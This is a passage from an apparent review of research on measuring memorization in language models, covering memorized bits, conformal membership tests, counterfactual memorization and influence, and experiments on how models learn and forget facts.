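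The deletion experiment measures a group effect, the combined influence of all exact copies of the passages. For about 40% of the passages, removing the exact copies did not change the model's output, presumably because other documents had almost the same wording. Exact reproduction of a passage can therefore depend on documents that contain only near copies of it.

### Counting memorized bits

Morris and colleagues argue that a model's completion of a text does not prove memorization, because people can get a model to output almost any text. Their definition compares how well the trained model predicts the text with how well a reference model does, so it does not require the model to output anything. The reference model represents what a model could know from general regularities.

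A text with probability $P$ contains $-\log_2 P$ bits of information, so a more surprising text contains more bits. What Morris and colleagues call unintended memorization is the number of bits that the trained model saves on a text $x$ compared with the reference. In practice they estimate it as

$$m(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{P_{\text{model}}(x),\, P_{\text{ref}}(x)\}$$

where the maximum keeps the result from falling below zero. Suppose the reference model gives the locker code a probability of 0.0001 and the trained model gives it 0.6. The trained model has then memorized 12.6 of the 13.3 bits in a random four-digit code. If both models give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.98, the trained model has memorized zero bits of the answer, however well it knows it.

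The result depends on the choice of reference. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger collection that included all of the trained model's data. Such a reference may also have memorized the locker notice, in which case the formula gives a value near zero for the code as well.

To measure how much a model can memorize, researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random tokens, which offer nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. As they added data, the total number of bits memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorize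 random labels.

If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter held for much larger models, a model with 140 training tokens per parameter could memorize about a fortieth of a bit per token. It could store exact copies of only a small part of its training data, and could retain the rest only as regularities that hold across many texts.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from which they had removed all exact duplicates. With little training data, a model could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With a lot of data, it completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, and they concluded that generalization explained all the remaining completions. That seems fair for this experiment, but ordinary training data contain many duplicates, and Carlini and colleagues found duplicated passages the easiest to extract.

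A model can also show signs of having seen a text that it cannot reproduce. In some of these experiments, Morris and colleagues could tell training texts from other texts very well by checking whether the model's loss was low, even though the model completed none of the training passages. This method stops working as the training data grow. They predict that for most modern language models, it will do no better than chance at identifying an average training text.

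### Comparison with unseen text

Cooper and colleagues object that both papers treat some texts as unseen when the training data may have contained near-duplicates of them. They instead count a text as a member of the training data if the data contain anything within a small edit distance of it. By that definition, the surviving passages with near-duplicates were members, so completing them is ordinary evidence of memorization.

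The disagreement with Liu and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they themselves found the near-duplicates and concluded that the usual definition of membership was too narrow. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, near-duplicates among the unseen passages would have raised the completion rate for those passages and so hidden some memorization, though it is unclear how much.

Cooper and colleagues propose judging every match by comparing the candidate text with controls, which are texts that resemble it in source, format and length but were not in the training data. The researcher uses the same procedure to measure how readily the model produces the candidate and the controls. A high probability for the candidate is evidence of memorization only if the controls have lower probabilities.

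To give this comparison a known error rate, they use a conformal test, which depends only on how the candidate ranks among the controls. With $N$ controls $W_1, \dots, W_N$, the candidate $s$ has the p-value

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls } W_i \text{ with } \text{score}(W_i) \geq \text{score}(s)}{N + 1}$$

where the score is usually the probability $P(s \mid p)$. The researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$ in advance and claims memorization if $\hat{p}(s) \leq \alpha$.

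Suppose the sports club wrote 19 more locker notices after the model's training ended. The model gives most of their codes a probability of around 0.0001. One code is 1234, though, and gets 0.01. Another is 2580, which runs straight down the middle of a keypad, and gets 0.002. Three older notices were in the training data:

| Notice in the training data | Probability of its code | Controls at least as high | p-value | Memorized at 5%? | Memorized at 10%? |
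|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locker 212 | 0.6 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | yes | yes |
| Locker 305 | 0.005 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | no claim | yes |
| Locker 118 | 0.0001 | 12 | 13/20 = 0.65 | no claim | no claim |

If locker 212's notice had been missing from the training data, its score would have been equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It would have come first by chance one time in 20, which gives the 5% false-positive rate. A researcher with 19 controls cannot guarantee a lower rate, and guaranteeing 1% would take at least 99 controls. The rate applies to each notice separately, so someone who tested a thousand unseen notices at 5% should expect about 50 false alarms.

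The notice for locker 118 fails the test even though it was in the training data. The model may have kept nothing of the notice, or it may need a different prompt to produce the code. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a text was absent from the training data or that the model didn't memorize it.

A matched comparison can also show that a method counts text as memorized when it wasn't. One earlier method counted a text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text made the model output it. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. They found a qualifying prompt for a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

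### Results for Wikipedia

OLMo 2 32B's training data are public, so Cooper and colleagues knew which Wikipedia passages the model had trained on. They took 5,000 of those passages from entries dated 2021 to 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of 10 or 50 tokens.

| Suffix | Training passages reproduced (greedy) | False-positive floor (greedy) | Probability needed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Memorized, after subtracting false positives |
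|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the same procedure flags controls. For 10-token suffixes, it is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. For 50-token suffixes, the floor is close to zero, and the only control flagged turned out to contain older text.

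The last two columns use exact probabilities instead of greedy decoding. The model often correctly predicts short continuations it hasn't memorized, so a 10-token suffix counts as memorized only if its probability is above 0.95. For a 50-token suffix, a probability of about one in 112,000 is enough. The longer suffixes therefore revealed more memorization, even though the model reproduced them less often.

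Cooper and colleagues also compared three sizes of OLMo 2 in this way. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the memorized share of 50-token suffixes rose from 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 11.38% for the 32-billion-parameter model. This comparison accounts for larger models being better at prediction, and it supports the earlier finding that they memorize more.

These results depend on the quality of the controls. The researchers checked their 5,000 controls and found older text in 12. Removing those 12 raised the memorized share of 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, so leaving them in had made the test too cautious. Poorly matched controls can have the opposite effect. If entries from 2024 are harder to predict for some other reason, such as describing newer events, the test will flag too many older passages. Sometimes no close match exists. Arthur Conan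 Doyle is dead, for example, so a researcher testing his Sherlock Holmes stories would have to use other detective fiction as controls and say so.

### Results for whole books

Cooper and colleagues also examined four books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, comparing each with a book that the same author published after the training data ended. For example, they compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his *The Secret of Secrets* from 2025. They scored every 50-token stretch of each book, given the 50 tokens before it. After removing quotations of older texts from the later book, they used its highest score as the threshold for the earlier one. Unlike the conformal test, this method has no false-positive rate, because the overlapping stretches of one book are not a random sample.

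The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was $10^{-21}$, and passages above it covered 68.5% of the book. Coverage was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It was close to zero for Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, although the model had trained on that book too.

A passage could be memorized even if the model gives it a probability of only $10^{-21}$. Spread evenly over 50 tokens, that is about 0.38 per token, so the model predicts each token fairly well but almost never gets all 50 right in a row. A 95% chance of producing the passage would require about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

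Within 100,000 attempts, the model could reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Cooper and colleagues suggest reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that both clears the threshold and appears within a realistic number of attempts. The term "verbatim recall" needs the same restriction, since it means that the model reproduces the wording.

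The rest of the 68.5% is evidence that training on the book's wording affected the model. Passages near the threshold are weaker evidence, because the threshold depends on the single most predictable passage in one other novel. Still, 55.6% of the book remains above a threshold 100,000 times higher, so the result does not depend heavily on the exact cutoff.

### Which copy the model memorized

A passage that clears the threshold could have come from any of several documents. Training data may include more than one copy of a popular novel, as well as reviews and fan pages that quote it. These can all raise the probability of the same words, and the test measures only that probability. Because Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as members, a positive result shows that the training data contained the passage or something very close to it.

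If three websites had copied the locker notice, the model might still give 4071 a probability of 0.6, and the p-value would still be 0.05. The test couldn't show whether the model had learned the code from one website or partly from each. To find out whether one particular copy mattered, researchers have to compare models trained with and without it, which is the idea behind counterfactual memorization.

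## Measuring what a model learned from a single document

Counterfactual memorization is how much better models predict a text when it was in their training data than when it was not, averaged over many training runs. If models predict the locker notice well only when trained on it, they learned something from the notice that the rest of the data did not supply.

### From labels to whole texts

The measure comes from research on classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "bird" to images. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, wanted to explain why classifiers fit even the mislabelled images in their training data. For a training procedure $A$ and a dataset $S$, he defined the memorization of the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ as

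$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $h$ is the trained classifier, which varies randomly between training runs. If 95% of classifiers trained on a picture give it its label, and 20% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.75. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

Feldman also argued that accurate classifiers have to memorize. The class "bird" covers many species and camera angles, and a dataset may include only one example of a rare kind. That example may resemble pictures the classifier will see later, or it may be an outlier. A single example is not enough to tell which, so a classifier that memorizes neither sort will make avoidable mistakes. Feldman illustrated this with 50,000 draws from 50,000 items, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common item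 is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the draws are items that occur only once, and failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Similarly, nothing in a language model's training data indicates whether anyone will ever ask for the locker code.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) say that leaving out each of 50,000 examples in turn would take millions of training runs to produce reasonably precise estimates. They instead trained each model on a random subset of the data. Every example is present for some models and absent for others, so a single set of models yields a score for every example. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing those images reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for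 a random set of the same size, which supports Feldman's argument.

Zhang, Jagielski and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the measure to language models. For a text $x$ it becomes

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the training data and $M$ is some measure of performance on $x$. They used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the true text before each one. This is easier than reciting the text, because a wrong guess does not throw off the guesses after it.

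They borrowed Tulving's distinction to explain what the score means. They assumed that information found in many documents gives a model semantic memory, and that information found only in individual documents gives it episodic memory, which they set out to detect. The labels fit loosely, since by this definition even the facts that the amnesic patients remembered without knowing where they had learned them would count as episodic. In the final version of the paper, published in 2023 under the same title, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues still mention the psychology but mostly write about "rare" and "common" information, which describes the measure better.

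### Scores for two million texts

Zhang and colleagues took the first 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random 25% of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300.

*TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, notes that a single pair of models trained on complementary halves of the data would give an unbiased but noisy estimate. Zhang and colleagues ranked the texts using separate sets of models and found that the rankings agreed closely once each set had about 96 models.

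Some scores from the news collection show the range:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Announcement from 1937, printed entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
| Greyhound racing results | 0.63 |
| Recipe for pork and noodle soup | 0.58 |
| Report on a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension | 0.28 |
| Notice about new options on a company's shares, written from a template | 0.04 |

The texts with the highest scores were mostly odd in form, such as tables, lists and mixtures of languages. Reports of particular events came next. Templates with many near-copies, including web pages for individual American postal codes, scored lowest. A high score may therefore mean only that the text looks unlike anything else in the data, and not necessarily that it contains a secret or even an interesting fact.

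A low score is also ambiguous. Some of the lowest scores belonged to the hardest texts, many of them badly formatted, which models could not predict even after training on them. Interpreting a low score therefore requires looking at the two averages behind it, which are both high for a template and both low for garbled text.

About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate in the collection. Among these, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Carlini and colleagues found the opposite trend with extraction tests.

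### Conditions that change the score

Zhang and colleagues trained the models in this experiment for 60 passes through the data so that small models would fit it well enough for a study of memorization. Accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five passes. By the end, the news models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in their training texts and 31.1% in unseen ones. That gap of 16.5 percentage points should be close to the average score, and part of it may come from the decline on unseen text.

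Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter measure, contextual memorization, that avoids this problem. It compares a model's loss on a text it was trained on with the lowest loss that a model trained without the text reached at any time. Suppose the loss without the text falls to 2.0 and then rises to 2.6 as the model overfits other texts, while the loss with the text ends at 1.8. Ghosh and colleagues express both measures as relative differences in loss, so counterfactual memorization is $(2.6 - 1.8)/2.6$, or 31%, and contextual memorization is $(2.0 - 1.8)/2.0$, or 10%.

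They explain the idea with an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so the English speaker relies more on memorization. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial language. When they counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorized the most frequent of three strings first and the rarest last. Both measures that subtract how well a model predicts the string without training on it reversed this order. The frequent string shared more grammatical rules with other strings, so a model could predict it fairly well even if every copy was missing from the training data.

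Most large models go through their data about once, which leaves a much fainter trace than repeated passes do. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of collections of up to 100 million web texts. They then used a model's loss on a text to infer whether it had trained on that text, using 128 other models to estimate the loss to expect with and without such training. After a single pass, the test ranked a random training text above a random unseen one less than 70% of the time for every model size, compared with 50% for guessing. For one small model, this rate rose from 62% to 74% when they trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

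How much a model retains from a document also depends on the size and order of the training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters on the same web text, and added passages, biographies and test questions to the data of one model in each pair. The number of copies of each added text was chosen at random, from none to 256. Models trained on 500 billion tokens retained the same insertions less well than models trained on 100 billion. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, a model with 1 billion parameters no longer showed signs of them at the end.

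There is also a mismatch between these averages and what the owner of locker 212 wants to know, which is whether one particular model learned the code. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that averaging over training runs measures how a type of model tends to behave. To study a particular model, they used saved copies of it from throughout its training. They measured how much the model's predictions of a batch of texts improved after it trained on them, and subtracted the improvement on held-out texts over the same period:

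$$\hat{\tau} = \big(\bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{batch}} - \big(\bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{held out}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average log-probability of the texts. If it rises by 20 for the batch and by 5 for the held-out texts, training on the batch accounts for 15 of the 20. The method assumes that without training on the batch, both groups would have improved equally. In the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, Lesci and colleagues found that every batch had some effect at first, but many effects were no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the data. The last batches had the strongest remaining effects. The estimate needs no retraining, but it averages over the texts in a batch, so it can't measure the effect of the locker notice alone.

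### Why copies lower the score

Suppose a model predicts 90% of a text's tokens correctly if it trained on at least one copy, and 30% otherwise. If the data contain only one copy, the score is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.60$. If there are more, a model trained without one copy may still have trained on another. With $k$ copies, each of which enters a model's training data independently with probability $r$, the score is

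$$\text{mem} = 0.6\,(1 - r)^{k-1}$$

because the chosen copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing. With the 25% samples that Zhang and colleagues used:

| Copies in the full data | Models without the chosen copy that saw another | Accuracy with it | Average accuracy without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
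| 20 | 99.6% | 0.90 | 0.897 | 0.0025 |

The rows differ only in the number of sources. A model trained on all the data predicts the text equally well in every row and could recite it equally easily. If three websites had copied the locker notice, each of the four copies would score 0.25, but the model could still reveal the code just as easily.

The score also depends on how the experimenter samples the training data. If each model trained on half the data instead of a quarter, a document with five copies would score 0.04 instead of 0.19. Including or excluding all copies together would bring the score back to 0.60, but only if the experimenter could find them all.

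Finding them is difficult because a copy need not be exact. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, invented 100 sequences of about 100 tokens, inserted each one into a book ten times and trained an existing model further on the books. They then measured how well the model's loss distinguished these sequences from 100 others that it had not seen, with 0.5 again meaning chance:

| Versions of each sequence in the training data | Detection |
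|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, identical | 0.90 |
| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced in each altered copy | 0.87 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced in each altered copy | 0.68 |

Versions that differed in a third of their tokens therefore still reinforced each other. Such near-copies are common. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences that Shilov and colleagues examined in The Pile, a large public training dataset, also had a near-copy that differed in at most four tokens.

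### Four cases

The form of what a model kept and the number of its sources enter the formula in different places. The difference between the two averages reflects the number of sources. The choice of $M$ determines which form counts. Per-token accuracy rewards a model for the exact words, but an experimenter could just as well set $M$ to the share of questions about the text's content that the model answers correctly. The table gives the scores one would expect:

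| Example | Sources | What the model kept | Score for exact words | Score for content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The locker notice | one | exact wording | high | high |
| A software licence | many | exact wording | near zero | near zero |
| The gist of one news article | one | content only | low | high |
| Grammar | many | content only | near zero | near zero |

Neither version of the score separates the licence from grammar, because removing any one document that contains either has little effect on what the model learns. An extraction test can separate them, since a model that has memorized the licence will continue it word for word. Extraction therefore shows whether a model has retained the wording, which complements counterfactual memorization's measure of dependence on a single document. Prashanth and colleagues expect high counterfactual memorization mainly among the rare texts that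 models reproduce, rather than among the licences and number sequences.

Wei and colleagues have some evidence that models can learn a text's wording without learning its content. They inserted puzzles from a fill-in-the-gap sentence test into the training data. When tested on those puzzles in a different format, their models did worse than on puzzles they had never seen. The models had kept some of the wording, but it did not help them with the content. In another experiment, one model trained on exact copies of biographies of invented people and a second trained on reworded versions. With many versions, the second model was better at giving a person's details from the name alone.

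Because retraining takes so much compute, researchers have looked for substitutes that need only the finished model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares how probable a suffix is after its own prefix with how probable it is after random other prefixes. For example, "John Doe" may be likely after "The murder was committed by" because it is a common placeholder name, in which case it would also be likely after many other prefixes. For 50 passages from Wikipedia, the ratio of the two probabilities had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an ordinary extraction test would label as memorized did not count as memorized under the new test.

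This substitute probably fails for the software licence. The licence's second paragraph is likely after the first and very unlikely after anything else, so the ratio is high even if the licence appears in thousands of documents. The test filters out common phrases but doesn't measure how many documents contain a passage.

### The effect of one text on another

The same set of models can also show how one text affects predictions of a different one. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual influence of a training text $x$ on a text $x'$ as

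$$\text{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x')\big]$$

When $x'$ is $x$ itself, this is counterfactual memorization, which is why researchers also call it self-influence.

For most unseen news articles, no single training text had a noticeable influence. The exceptions mostly shared wording with a training text:

| Training text and unseen text | Influence |
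|---|---|
| The same article at two web addresses | 0.378 |
| Nearly identical reports about a book by Benedict XVI | 0.121 |
| Slightly reworded reports of an ice hockey game | 0.067 |
| Reports of a turkey recall, one much more detailed | 0.036 |

Zhang and colleagues say that overlapping text can usually explain the influence they found. They suspect that more capable models would show strong influence between texts that share a meaning but not wording, but they had no suitable data to test this. Per-token accuracy would also detect such influence poorly, because it gives no credit for a correct paraphrase. The gist of a single article is therefore the case with the least evidence.

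Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, used influence to study what self-influence misses. They assembled 1,500 question-answer pairs, of which 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 originals in five versions each, with the versions differing by about one token in the answer. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, each time on a random selection that included each pair with a probability of one half. They could then calculate each pair's influence on every other pair, measured by how much training on the first lowered the loss on the second.

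| Average | Unique pairs | Pairs with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap of the model's answer with the original (0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

When Meeus and colleagues gave the model the questions, its answers overlapped about five times as much with the original answers for the pairs with near-duplicates as for the unique pairs. Someone who looked only at self-influence would conclude that the model had memorized the unique pairs much better.

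Self-influence fell by a factor of about three. If a single version had been enough for the model to learn the answer, as in the example with copies above, four other versions would have reduced self-influence by a factor of 16. Each version apparently still lowered the loss when others were present, so the simple example exaggerates how quickly self-influence falls as copies are added. The comparison is rough because the versions were not identical and loss, unlike accuracy, has no ceiling.

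One of the model's answers also shows that a model can reproduce a document's wording while getting facts wrong. In the original, a fish wholesaler named Lee Lantz invented the name "Chilean sea bass" in 1977. The model credited a "John L. L. Smith" in the 1960s, then listed, almost word for word, the names Lantz had considered and rejected. Measured by overlap, this answer would count as substantial memorization, even though it names the wrong person.

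Meeus and colleagues suggest looking at all the influences on a text instead of self-influence alone. The text probably has one source if the largest influence is far above the second largest, and probably has near-duplicates if several are about equal. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, without adding any duplicates. Among images with above-average self-influence, they picked the one whose two largest influences were closest together. Its self-influence was 0.6680, and the influence of another, nearly identical image was 0.6681.

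This works when a fact has only a few sources, each with a measurable influence. When a fact has thousands of sources, such as the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, each sentence's influence would probably be smaller than the random variation between training runs. The two largest measured influences would then be close together by chance, whether or not those sentences were about Warsaw.

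## Knowledge drawn from many documents

Abstracted knowledge should pass three tests. A model should be able to use it in wording it never trained on, apply it to new cases, and keep it after retraining without any one source. A model that recites a software licence but cannot explain its terms fails the wording test. A model that outputs "Try 4071" can give the locker code in new wording, but would lose the code if retrained without the notice. The Warsaw fact should pass all three tests, because the model can answer a reworded question, work out which river runs through Poland's capital, and keep the fact after retraining without any one of the thousands of sentences that state it. For the source test, an experimenter has to remove a document and its copies, since any remaining copy could keep the fact in the model.

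### Learning invented facts

Nobody can list every document that supports a real fact, so researchers often invent facts, as Schacter and colleagues did for their patients. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model make up events and write a fact sheet about each one. From each sheet, the model wrote documents in five styles, such as news reports and blog posts, and questions about their contents. The researchers then trained existing models with up to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. They tested these models only on questions that the question-writing model could not answer without the documents.

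With enough repetition, the models reproduced the last 50 tokens of their training documents exactly, but they gained usable knowledge earlier. During roughly the first 500 steps, when they saw the fictional documents fewer than five times, they got better at predicting both the training documents and unseen documents about the same events, and at answering multiple-choice questions. With further training, they kept getting better at predicting the training documents but got worse at predicting the unseen ones.

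Models trained only on the fact sheets memorized them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. This looks like verbatim recall without much usable knowledge. However, the training set had only about 66 fact sheets, so training repeated each one far more often than each document. Either too much repetition or too little variety of wording could explain the result.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded all documents about one third of the events from training, yet accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as for the events covered in training. The models may have learned what this kind of fictional document tends to contain, or the invented events may have overlapped. Either way, much of the improvement did not come from learning particular facts, so testing on invented facts does not guarantee that the source of a correct answer is known.

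Other experiments support the idea that varied wording helps. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments on synthetic data in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence patterns during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Variety may not be enough, though. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), researchers trained some models on text that stated each invented fact in ten ways, such as "The capital city of X is Y", and others on text that referred to the answer only indirectly, through an attribute such as a colour. They then used comparisons and negations to test whether the models had learned the fact or merely that two names go together. A model that has only linked "Poland" with "Warsaw" may also assign a high probability to "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is not". The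 models trained on indirect references behaved as if they knew the facts.

The result also depends on how the question is asked. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models learn to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, so a multiple-choice test can give a different result from an open question. It also cites experiments in which models fine-tuned on "A is B" did not learn "B is A", so a model that can recall a fact in one wording may fail to recall it in another.

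### How facts build up and fade

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked step by step how models learned invented facts. (This is a different Chang from the one behind TrackStar.) The researchers resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different wording, with 100 training steps between appearances. For each passage, the researchers tested whether the model could complete a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a sentence that combined information from several parts of the passage.

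Each encounter raised the probability of the right completion at once, most for the original sentence, less for the paraphrase and least for the combination. The gain then faded until the next encounter. To measure the fading, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain remained $t$ steps after its last peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

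Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of the right completion, so $R$ is 1 at the peak and 0 when nothing is left. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

Identical copies gave larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on the paraphrase test, but those gains also tended to fade faster, and by the end of the experiment the two were about equal. A larger $a$ means faster forgetting. In a model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, $a$ for combined information was 0.20 after identical copies and 0.15 after paraphrases. At the latest stage tested, after 1.5 trillion tokens, the order reversed, with 0.16 after identical copies and 0.19 after paraphrases, which weakens the evidence that paraphrases slow forgetting.

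Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn a fact only if the gap between encounters stays below some threshold. Above it, each gain in the fact's probability disappears before the next one arrives, however long training lasts. Sentences about Warsaw come up often enough for their gains to accumulate, but a fact mentioned only rarely may never become the model's most probable answer. Chang and colleagues extrapolated the threshold from the fitted lines and expect it to vary between facts.

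If this is right, a model's knowledge of Warsaw depends more on continued reinforcement from many sentences than on storing a fact once. Later studies have found that such knowledge can weaken during training. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for looking inside models at different stages of training, shows one model that ranked "oxygen" first after "Water is made of hydrogen and" at step 8,000 but no longer did at step 143,000. Another ranked "Paris" first as the location of the Eiffel Tower at step 32,000 but third by the end of training. These are single examples from small models. *LMEnt* (2025) finds that how often a fact appears does not by itself determine whether a model learns or forgets it.

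Further training on the same documents does not necessarily help a model recall their facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same documents for 100 passes. Its loss on them fell and then levelled off, but its recall of their facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. A low loss on a text is therefore poor evidence that a model can use the information in it.

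### Removing the documents behind a fact

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a model's knowledge of real facts when the documents behind them are replaced. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which have published checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). They looked for facts, such as the capital of France, that a model first got right at one checkpoint and still knew later. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced certain documents in the data that came next, and repeated that stretch of training.

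In one version, the researchers replaced the documents that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France (0.5% to 4.7% of the total). Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. In a harsher version, they replaced every document that mentioned either entity (17% to 44% of the total), and accuracy on those facts was no better than the baseline. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the harsher removal had not simply damaged the models in general.

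The facts that survived the milder removal pass a stricter source test than removing one document, at least for that stretch of training. However, Nadkarni and colleagues repeated only 150 or 500 steps near the beginning of pretraining, so the models had already been trained on earlier documents about the same entities. Documents that mention Paris without France may also have helped the models answer correctly. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out more generally that models rarely learn facts in isolation, because other facts can supply the answer or allow a good guess.

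Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from a much longer stretch of training. They took a model with 572 million parameters that had trained on English, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. Before doing so they removed sentences connected with 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death. The models then had to choose each right answer in Persian from five similar options:

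| Sentences removed from the Persian text | Share of the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Those naming both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All those naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Random ones naming neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The English model scored 26.0% without any Persian training. Removing random text did no harm, so the content of the removed sentences mattered. Removing only the sentences that named both subject and answer left about two thirds of the advantage over the English model. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model assembled facts from neighbouring sentences. For example, a biography may name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that "he" died in Princeton.

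The same experiment is a severe test of new wording, since the model had to use in Persian what it had read in English. Only a minority of the facts transferred. Without any Persian sentence about the subjects, the model correctly answered in Persian only 39.9% of the questions it got right in English. The English model scored 27.5% on the same measure.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) goes further and replaces names throughout the pretraining data. Although about one mention in ten was missed, models trained on this data did little better than chance on factual questions when they had no documents to consult. This fits the result of the harsher removal by Nadkarni and colleagues, that a model's knowledge of facts about an entity depends on text that names the entity, including text that doesn't state those facts.

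### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

Abstraction is easier to look for in grammar, because a model can apply a grammatical rule to any number of new sentences. Patil and colleagues deleted the sentences that showed a construction directly and found that models could still learn it, so other sentences must have supplied the knowledge. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built on this experiment and looked for those other sentences across 15 grammatical phenomena.

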